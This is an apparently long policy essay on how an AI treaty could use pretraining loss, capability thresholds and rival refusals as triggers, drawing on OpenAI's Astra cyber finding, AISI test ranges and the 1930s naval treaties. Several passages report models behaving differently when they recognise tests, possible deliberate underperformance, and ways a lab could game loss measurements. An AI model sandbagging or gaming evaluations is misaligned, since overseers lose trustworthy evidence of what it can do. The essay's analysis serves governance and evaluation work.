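Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), appeared on 4 December. Kaplan, a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A laboratory could therefore plan a run to stay within the limit, which it could not do if the limit were based on a test of the finished model.

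The first drawback of pretraining loss is that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The score is AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
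| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, but its loss was only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four and scored 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, makes the same point in more general terms. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

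Ivanov estimated how much this matters using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the result carries over to the leading companies, a fixed loss limit could at most halve the pace of progress. After two years, models under the limit would have gained about 14 points, roughly what they would otherwise gain in one.

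That delay is useful, but it doesn't put a ceiling on capability. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate would transfer, especially if loss limits left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Companies would then put more money and talent into both, so the real slowdown could be smaller. A and B would have to tighten a loss limit over time, as they would a compute cap, though for a different reason.

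The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test text, because the negative logarithm of a probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, yet the model could be arbitrarily capable. B's laboratory could use a milder version of this trick, teaching a base model to assign a probability of one in 500 million to one correct token in every hundred. Each of these tokens would add about 20 to the total loss, raising the average by about 0.2, so a model with a true loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of 0.90. The laboratory could then reverse the change in post-training.

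An inspector who looked at individual tokens would catch something that crude, but there are probably subtler methods. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible measures, but concedes that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy.

The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more RL, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk that models acquire aims their developers did not intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This concern weighs against the monitoring argument in Pachocki's September essay. Pretraining produces ability that monitors can't read in the chain of thought, and RL may teach models to misbehave. There isn't enough evidence to say which is worse, so limiting only one of them looks unwise.

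Kaplan would keep loss alongside three other measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and others, according to oaoage, and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit its practices. The other three measures do fairly well at covering what loss misses, but Kaplan's reply, as oaoage and 凤凰网 describe it, doesn't attach a number to any of them. Without numbers, they can inform a judgment about whether to slow down but can't yet serve as the indicator in a clause.

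### What a treaty would need

A company can compare the pretraining loss of its own models without outside help, but comparing models from different companies or countries requires a common scale, which does not yet exist. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own data, so the levels of their loss curves can't be compared.

Even a shared text would not be enough, because companies split text differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one tokenizer splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, the results are

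1,170 ÷ 1,300 = 0.90 and 1,170 ÷ 1,700 = 0.69.

The second model would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.70 although it is no better than the first. Dividing the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters, fixes this. Ivanov made a correction of this kind. Such a correction is easy once everyone agrees on it, but a treaty would have to specify it. Otherwise, A and B could each choose the version that favored them.

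Choosing the text is harder. If it is mostly English, a Chinese model of equal general ability may do worse on it and so have more room under the limit. The text should therefore include both languages and several kinds of writing. It should also be new to every model and kept secret, so that no laboratory can train on it or deliberately make its model predict it badly. Fresh text may be easier or harder to predict than last year's, so inspectors would have to run a few old reference models on each new batch and adjust for the difference.

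Inspectors would also need access to base models that companies have not released. They can't calculate pretraining loss from a chatbot's answers, because post-training has changed the model and the answers don't include the probabilities the model assigned to them. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed would be one way to get this access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor measures such as the share of AI research that AI performs and how the company divides its compute. Giving the same access to people who report to A's government would be a much larger step for B.

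Access to one model wouldn't prove that B had no others. Inspectors would still have to count chips and running time to work out how many large runs had taken place, and then ask for the base model from each. They would therefore have to do all the work of policing a compute cap and measure loss as well. The treaty would also have to define where pretraining ends. Otherwise a laboratory could stop at a loss of 0.71, have its model measured, then keep training it on plain text and call that post-training.

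Disclosure could also help rivals. Pachocki acknowledged that the published figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and the same information might help a rival state decide whether it could win a race. Inspectors could keep the numbers confidential and report only whether each model is within the limit, but then the parties would have no data to trigger a review of the pace. Alternatively, the inspectors could calculate the yearly change and announce only that it had passed an agreed amount.

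No amount of access would stop laboratories from improving their methods while the limit is in force. Stein-Perlman objects that a limit on the models developers may train lets algorithmic progress accumulate, and that the slowdown would probably end abruptly if China stole the results. Withdrawal creates the same danger. If B's researchers spent three years improving their methods at a permitted loss, B could leave the agreement and train a far stronger model in its first run, possibly within months. Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps, which also limit the experiments that produce such methods if they cover a laboratory's total compute. Without such a cap, a loss limit would expose A to a larger jump the longer the agreement lasted.

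## Can a capability evaluation have legal force?

Compute and pretraining loss are proxies for what the models can do, which is what A and B worry about. An agreement could instead attach a duty directly to a named ability. AI companies already make such promises, and in 2026 one of them had to act on its promise.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls such a promise an if-then commitment. In the general form given in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, once a model has some capability X, its developer must have certain protections ready, and must hold back the model's development or release until they are. His main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to ensure that users could not get such advice from it and that terrorists could not steal its weights.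 A developer that couldn't do both should not even store the model.

Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire, meaning a condition that triggers a new duty for the developer. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the capability next year can sign the same commitment as people who doubt it will ever arrive and so expect to pay for little more than the tests.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, considered which capabilities deserve a tripwire. A good candidate comes from a plausible threat, might emerge fairly soon, and needs countermeasures that are hard to put in place. It also has a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in losses, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion. Karnofsky proposed six capabilities: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyber operations, one for persuasion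 and one for the automation of AI research.

The description of a tripwire should also be specific enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For a weapons tripwire, an amateur might attempt a safe task as difficult as making the weapon, with the model as the only adviser. If the amateur succeeds, no better test remains, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should act as if the model may well have the capability.

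Company thresholds at the time were much vaguer. Google DeepMind's referred to "significantly enabling a non-expert" and OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance". This vagueness did little harm while models failed even the easy tests, because they were far below the thresholds on any reading. Once models pass the easy tests, whether they have crossed a threshold depends on how its wording is interpreted.

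Legislators have mostly borrowed these thresholds instead of writing their own. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to follow it. A company's threshold therefore has some legal force in California, but the company chooses it and can change it by publishing a new version with reasons. The EU AI Act gives tests a more direct role, since benchmarks can help to show that a model has "high impact capabilities", but it sets no pass mark. (A January 2026 guide listed in METR's *Notes* covers SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.)

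### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

The best-documented case is the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. At the lower "High" level, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise a model's risks before deploying it. At the Critical level, it must also sufficiently minimise them during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

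OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the level. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It can also reach the level by devising and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets from end to end, given only a high-level goal. The definition leaves open three questions a lawyer would want answered: how many systems are "many", what makes a target "hardened", and how much an attack must differ from earlier ones to be "novel".

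After a few days of internal tests on a model called Astra, OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It announced this the next day, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

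More evidence followed. SecurityWeek reported that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, found two zero-days on its own and broke out of a browser's protective sandbox. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, reports a success rate of 39 percent on its hard challenges, up from 17 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any of the "elite" ones. Astra's rate on the medium challenges was only 30 percent, which is a reason not to read much into the tester's difficulty labels. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) upgraded the finding from "cannot rule out" to "meets". Two days later the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

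The commitment did change OpenAI's behaviour. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. But only four weeks passed between the first finding and the release, and OpenAI wrote the definition, judged the evidence and approved its own safeguards. It was also rewriting the framework that August. The changes may have been improvements, but no state would accept a treaty that its rival could rewrite as one of the rival's models approached the threshold.

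OpenAI had already softened the consequence once. According to Karnofsky's primer, the original framework barred the company from further developing a model that still scored Critical after mitigations.

### The Zero Energy tests

In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its own evidence. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on AISI's hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network. AISI built the range, Zero Energy, with help from a security firm and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It had planted a weak route for models to find in an earlier range, but planted none in this one.

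Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models started on one machine with no login details for the company's systems. They were told only to take administrative control of its research systems.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
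| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating because both Astra models devised and carried out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

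Now suppose the models belonged to B, and a finding of "Critical" released A from the cap. B would have several grounds to dispute the finding. AISI had misconfigured a router, so the models could make their traffic appear to come from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. B could argue that an attack that skipped this first stage was not end to end. B could also dispute the word "hardened". The range had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had turned off one group of Windows defences because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

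The error doesn't undo the main result. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and failed every time, and the Astra models still had a great deal to work out once they were inside. AISI also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or better tools might have taken the models further. But the error does weaken the case that they met the exact wording of the threshold, which would matter a lot in a treaty dispute. In its next version, AISI will test starting from outside the network and from inside it separately. There was no dispute in December because OpenAI had already declared the rating itself, but a treaty test would have to hold up even when a party wanted the result thrown out.

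### What a treaty would have to fix

The table shows one set of rules that A and B might adopt for a cyber threshold, with illustrative numbers.

| What to fix | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Task set | Five simulated networks from different builders, each checked for set-up errors before use |
| Tools and effort | Safeguards off, an agreed set of tools, and up to 500 million tokens a run |
| Pass mark | Control of at least three of the five networks, each in at least half of the runs |
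| Margin of error | A 95 percent confidence interval, with a rule for which end of it counts |
| Who runs the test | A joint team, with staff from both states present at every run |
| Unreleased models | Every model above a stated training compute, within 30 days of the end of training |
| Appeal | One repeat on corrected networks, within 60 days |

The parties first need to agree on what the test is supposed to show. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations distinguishes tests of what a model can be made to do, tests of how well its safeguards hold, and comparisons between models. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards when it ran Zero Energy, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. Disabling the safeguards is the right choice for a training cap, because B's government could have its own laboratories remove them.

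Access is harder, because testers currently get it by consent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claims for METR, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. For an earlier report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see their chains of thought. The companies had no editorial control, but they could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed. A would need a right of access that B could not withdraw when the results started to look bad.

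Inspectors also need to know which version of a model they have. In spring 2026, AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier network called The Last Ones. The earlier checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If B could choose which checkpoint to hand over, it could partly control the score.

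The right to appeal matters most when the test itself has gone wrong. A set-up error like the one in Zero Energy should lead to a repeat on a corrected network. If the correction is quick, the repeat is cheap, at about $2,000 for twelve runs at $168 each. A review triggered by the finding can go ahead while the appeal is pending, but a release from the cap should wait for the outcome.

### When the margin of error crosses the line

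METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes about half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Suppose states A and B have agreed on a trigger that fires when any model in either state has a time horizon above 8 hours. B has a model whose best estimate is above 8 hours, but the interval around that estimate includes values below 8 hours too. Whether the trigger fires depends on which state has the burden of proof and what it has to prove.

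| Rule | Test | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|
| A must prove that the model is over the line | Is the lower end, 5.3 hours, above 8? | No |
| The best estimate decides | Is 12 hours above 8? | Yes |
| B must prove that the model is under the line | Is the upper end, 66 hours, below 8? | Yes, because B cannot prove it |

OpenAI's standard in August, "cannot rule out", works like the last row. It allowed the company to act after a few days of testing, before it had enough evidence to say that Astra met the threshold.

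Who should bear the burden of proof depends on what the trigger does, as does the choice between one indicator and two. B should have to prove that its model is below the threshold to avoid a review, but A should have to prove that the model is above it to be released from the cap.

For some tests, more runs would settle whether a model passes. The later Mythos checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives a confidence interval from about 31 to 83 percent. If the pass mark were 50 percent, the model would need to maintain that success rate over about 100 runs before the lower end of the interval exceeded the mark. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost roughly $17,000, a trivial amount for a government. A model that succeeded in 12 of 12 runs would need no more, because its interval would be about 76 to 100 percent.

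Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in ten runs each, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 3 against 6 about 37 percent of the time. With so few runs, a clause triggered by a doubling of the success rate would be far too sensitive.

More runs would narrow the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon much less. That interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks, and for many of these it had only a guess at how long a human would take. Confidence intervals can also leave out errors in the method. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14 percent. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by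 a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 12 hours could then become about 5 hours or about 28.

A trigger based on a tenfold increase in time horizon would describe a minor event at one point on the scale and a major one at another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A and B should therefore specify an absolute level and the statistical method for measuring it, or they will end up arguing about how to calculate it.

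### Why a score may be wrong

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, AISI reported results at different token limits, up to 100 million, because models complete more steps when they can use more tokens. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. AISI said GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

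A success is therefore usually stronger evidence than a failure. A model that fails may just not have had enough help, while one that takes over a network has shown that it can, unless it cheated, had seen the answers or benefited from a faulty set-up. High scores can still exaggerate how useful a model is in practice. METR researchers found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests of a popular coding benchmark.

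Tests also quickly become too easy. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and meant it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Because both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, AISI could use the range to distinguish them only by time and cost. METR has the same problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. If horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months, the best model's horizon will reach a test's longest tasks in about seven months, even if those tasks start at four times that horizon. Replacing the test is expensive, because a panel that timed two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would have to pay for 3,200 hours of work.

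A saturated test (one that the best models nearly always pass) can still show that a model has crossed the threshold the test was built for. The parties can't use it to measure how far past that threshold the model is, so it is no use for a second, higher threshold.

Another problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. In a METR note of 16 November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to examine 19 alignment evaluations, which test how a model chooses to behave, and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

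A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls this result, from a couple of days' work on one task, very tentative. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in Anthropic's own audits, awareness of being tested also appeared to shape a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect on the results.

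It is not obvious whether a model will do better or worse in an evaluation than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and the right and wrong explanations moved the results in opposite directions.

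Nearly all of this evidence concerns behaviour, so it is unclear how much recognising a test distorts measures of ability. A model that knows it is taking a capability test might try just as hard as usual. A's worry is that it could instead deliberately underperform, either because of its own aims or because its developer trained it to. METR considered this possibility when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two checks that made it more confident in the results: an automated review of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances. Both depend on the developer's cooperation, and the review also needs reasoning that monitors can still read.

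A treaty would make this worse, because laboratories would have the same reasons to distort test scores as they would measurements of algorithmic efficiency. A state that wanted to train larger models might also try to make its rival's models look threatening. OpenAI's declaration that Astra was Critical was fairly credible because it delayed the company's own work, but a declaration under a treaty deserves much less trust when it suits the party making it.

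### Secret tests, joint testing and safety margins

Keeping the tasks secret is a good defence against a laboratory that trains on the answers, and against a model that has memorised similar problems. It doesn't make a test look real or ensure that the testers try hard enough. Secrecy also becomes harder to maintain each time the tasks are used. B may be able to record the tasks if the test runs on its own computers, but running it on the inspectors' computers requires B to hand over its model's weights. Using each task set only once is safest, but a network that takes five months to build is too expensive to discard every quarter.

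Joint testing helps more with trust. If staff from both states watch the same runs and keep the same logs, neither state can later claim that the other made up the result, and they are more likely to catch an error like the misconfigured router. Joint testing also partly solves the effort problem, because A's experts will push B's model as hard as they can. The main drawback is that the logs of a successful attack on a hardened network would help an attacker. B may not want A to see how its model succeeded, and other countries may not want either of them to know. A and B could ask a third country's institute to run the most sensitive tests, or share only the result and enough of the log to confirm it.

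When models can recognise a test, evaluators can instead assess them on records of real use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, suggest real chat data as a complement to written tests and mention governments among those who need realistic evaluations. Such data is better suited to detecting everyday misbehaviour than rare, dangerous abilities, because few ordinary users request tasks that would reveal those abilities, such as taking over a well-defended company.

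A safety margin is the only one of these remedies that doesn't require finding the cause of an error. Karnofsky's primer recommends a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests suggest a model is near the tripwire. If A and B are worried about models with an 8-hour horizon, they could put the line at 4 hours. The trigger would then fire for Opus 4.6 even if A had to prove the case, because the lower end of the interval is 5.3 hours. But a twofold margin wouldn't cover a systematic error of a factor of 2.3, which would require a line at about 3.5 hours.

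A margin causes earlier alarms about weaker models. Claude Opus 4.5 came out two and a half months before Opus 4.6 and had a horizon of about five hours. Under a rule based on the best estimate, it would have crossed a 4-hour line but not an 8-hour one. This is acceptable if the trigger only starts a review, which would have begun about ten weeks sooner. But if the trigger released A from the cap, a model still well below the level both states had agreed to worry about would have freed A to train larger models.

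## How can a party show that a rival has broken through?

A capability evaluation needs a model to test. If a rival's laboratory won't hand its model over, a party has to argue from chip purchases, informants and the questions its rival declines to answer. Britain, France and the United States had the same difficulty in the 1930s, when they suspected Japan of building battleships well above the limit they had accepted for themselves. The naval treaties are a useful precedent because their drafters tried several kinds of trigger over fourteen years, and governments used at least three of them.

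### What the naval treaties allowed

The Washington Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. No new battleship or battlecruiser could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore of more than 16 inches. Under Article XXI, a party could call a conference if, in its own opinion, a change of circumstances materially affected its naval security (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The limits stayed in force unless the parties agreed to amend them. Letting a party judge for itself whether the condition is met does little harm in a clause like this, because a false claim would only get it a meeting.

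The same article separately required the United States to arrange a conference on new technology after the treaty had been in force for eight years. The conference would consider what changes "technical and scientific developments" might require, and nobody had to prove that anything had been invented. But the treaty took effect in August 1923, so a government worried by a new design in 1925 would have had to wait six years or use the first part of the article.

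The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan, but not for France and Italy. The drafters therefore included an "escalator clause", Article 21. If a party believed that an outsider's new ships materially affected its security, it could announce the increase it needed, give its reasons and go ahead. The other two could then make a proportionate increase in the same category, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Britain later invoked the clause to keep five cruisers. Japan's ambassador in Washington, Saito, replied that Japan would keep one of its own, the 3,120-ton *Tsushima*. The clause had settled in advance whether the others could respond, and the two countries' increases came to six ships in total.

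Japan then gave notice, on 29 December 1934, that it would end the Washington Treaty, and walked out of the next London conference on 15 January 1936, according to a list on Cultural Japan of exhibits from the Tokyo war crimes trial. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that March. It limited individual ships but not the size of fleets. The text on NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, contains two very different triggers based on a rival's behaviour.

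The first concerned guns. The new limit was 14 inches, but if any party to the Washington Treaty failed to agree to it by 1 April 1937, the limit would be 16 inches. According to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, Britain planned to tell Tokyo that Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had also accepted 14 inches (the Soviets with an exception for two ships), and that Japan had to decide whether to be the only one opposed. Japan refused on 27 March, and the limit became 16 inches. The event that raised the limit was the lack of an agreement by a known date, so nobody had to find out what guns Japan was making, and silence would have had the same effect as a refusal.

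The second trigger, Article 25, covered tonnage. It applied if an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits, and it worked in three steps:

1. A party that wanted to exceed the limits told the others how far it meant to go, and why.
2. The parties consulted and tried to keep the departures as small as possible.
3. Three months after the first notice, every party could exceed the limits for the rest of the treaty's life, unless they had agreed otherwise.

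(Navy General Board, a naval history website, notes that people often confuse the two and assume that the tonnage limit also rose automatically.) Each party could judge for itself how large a response its security required. But the event that justified a response was a fact about a ship, and the drafters named nobody to confirm it.

Article 26 covered any other change of circumstances that a party thought affected its security. It allowed the party to depart from its announced building programme for the current year, but not from the limits on ships. The more vaguely defined event therefore allowed a smaller departure, and an AI agreement could sensibly do the same.

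### From rumours to a new limit

In 1936, naval attachés in Tokyo were already expecting one or more Japanese battleships of up to 50,000 tons, according to another telegram published by the U.S. State Department. Japan laid the keel of the first, the *Yamato*, on 4 November 1937 (Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020)). By early 1938 there were "persistent and cumulative reports" of ships over the limits, the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard (1938)). A member mentioned 43,000 tons in a question, and Time magazine reported 46,000.

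On 5 February the three governments delivered notes in Tokyo asking for assurances that the reports were wrong. Britain said that if it did not receive them by 20 February, it would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was building or had authorised such ships, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938). Japan replied on 12 February. It declined to give any information or assurances and turned down talks on future limits, Eden reported in Hansard.

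Japan's ambassador in London later called at the Foreign Office on his own initiative to ask what assurances would be enough. Johnson, who was running the American embassy, sent Washington the British answer. Japan would have to state that it had not built and did not intend to build ships outside the limits, give its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and warn the others before changing its mind. Japan could have the same information in return, and Britain would not publish the figures, but nothing came of the proposal.

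The three governments still had no proof. The French representative said that his government could not establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships. On 8 March the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, sent instructions to London that President Roosevelt had marked "OK". Hull (1938) admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship over the limits and called the use of Article 25 "open to serious objection". He argued instead that Japan's refusal to give information affected American security. That argument seems to fit Article 26 better, but on its face Article 26 would not have let the United States build a bigger battleship.

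About three weeks later the United States invoked the escalator clause anyway, alongside Britain. In its note, summarised in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Britain relied on a presumption to fill the gap in the evidence. Because Japan had refused to deny the reports Britain had received, Britain had "no alternative but to regard them as being substantially correct". France did not invoke the clause, and said it would do so only if another European power exceeded 35,000 tons.

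During the three months of consultation, the parties argued about how far to go. Hull had not wanted a new upper limit, but at a meeting on 12 April the British and French pressed for one. The British said that even a high limit was better than none. The French feared that without one, the continental powers would start building and the competition might spread to smaller ships. Kennedy, the American ambassador, also reported that the British admiral chairing the meeting had pointedly reminded those present that the wording of Article 25 was the American delegation's own.

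On 30 June the three governments signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. The navy minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the three could agree on, and that Britain did not intend for now to build anything over 40,000 tons (Hansard). Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and Italy joined in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

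### What Japan was building

The suspicion was correct, but every estimate was too low. The *Yamato* had nine 18.1-inch guns and displaced 72,000 tons fully loaded, according to HistoryNet. Its "standard" displacement, the measure used in the treaties, leaves out fuel and is usually given as about 64,000 tons.

| Estimate | Tons | Guns |
|---|---|---|
| Attachés in Tokyo, 1936 | up to 50,000 | – |
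| Question in Parliament, February 1938 | 43,000 | – |
| Time, February 1938 | 46,000 | – |
| US naval intelligence, 1942 | 45,000 | 16-inch |
| US ship designers, February 1944 | at least 60,000 | 18-inch |
| The finished ship, standard displacement | about 64,000 | 18.1-inch |

American experts came close to working out the guns' size only when they had photographs of the ship, six years after the notes. Japan had given the guns the false name "special type 40 cm", which is just under 16 inches. Edwin Layton, an intelligence officer with the US Pacific Fleet, believed they were 16-inch guns until a prisoner captured on Saipan explained the Japanese navy's jokes about the name (NavWeaps).

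The three governments therefore had enough evidence to say that Japan had broken through the limit, but poor evidence of how far. They still had to choose a new limit, and it was about 19,000 tons short of the *Yamato*. The automatic gun trigger had the same weakness. It worked as its drafters intended, but the resulting limit was still two inches below the guns Japan was installing. A state that proves a rival's AI breakthrough will probably have the same problem, since a leaked boast or a sudden purchase of chips may show that something has happened without showing how capable the new model is. The parties would be wise to treat the first revised cap as provisional and set a date to review it.

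### Refusal as a trigger

Britain's device is attractive to A because it replaced something nobody could prove with the question of whether Japan gave the assurances by 20 February, which anyone could see. It also protected Britain's sources, because Article 25 required a party to give reasons, and Britain cited "reports received" and Japan's refusal without saying where the reports came from.

A refusal to answer is stronger evidence of a breakthrough when a state without one would rarely refuse. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that B has or hasn't made a breakthrough, and that B would refuse 90 percent of the time if it had. If B would refuse only 10 percent of the time without a breakthrough, a refusal raises the probability of one from 50 percent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 percent. If B would refuse 60 percent of the time without one, a refusal raises the probability only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9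 + 0.6) = 60 percent.

Japan had plenty of innocent reasons to refuse. Its officials argued that a weaker navy needs secrecy, and one told reporters that giving assurances would be a step back toward "the yoke of the ratio system", the treaties under which Japan had accepted a smaller fleet (New Zealand Herald's *Strong Cruisers* (1938)). The deadline made things worse. Naval circles in Tokyo called the notes an affront that had hardened even moderate officers, according to Papers Past's *Details Refused*. Britain's inference was right, but it was weaker than its note suggested. The same inference failed badly in Iraq, as described below.

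An AI agreement could make refusal more informative by making it harder to excuse. The terms Britain offered the ambassador in private, a two-way exchange of information with no figures published, would have been a better opening than a public ultimatum. A treaty could go further and list the questions each state must answer. For example, a state might have to say within 30 days whether any laboratory on its territory had matched the agreed reference model with less than a stated amount of compute. B would have agreed to answer, whereas Japan had signed nothing that obliged it to. Without a list, A could demand something no state would hand over, such as a model's weights, and treat the refusal as proof of a breakthrough.

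The larger flaw in treating a refusal to answer as a trigger is that it rewards lying. Japan could have avoided the trigger in February 1938 by sending false assurances, and the table suggests it might not have been caught for years. An innocent state that refused to answer out of secrecy would still have set it off. An agreement that lets parties ask questions should therefore also let them check some of the answers, and a refusal alone should lead only to an inspection or a review.

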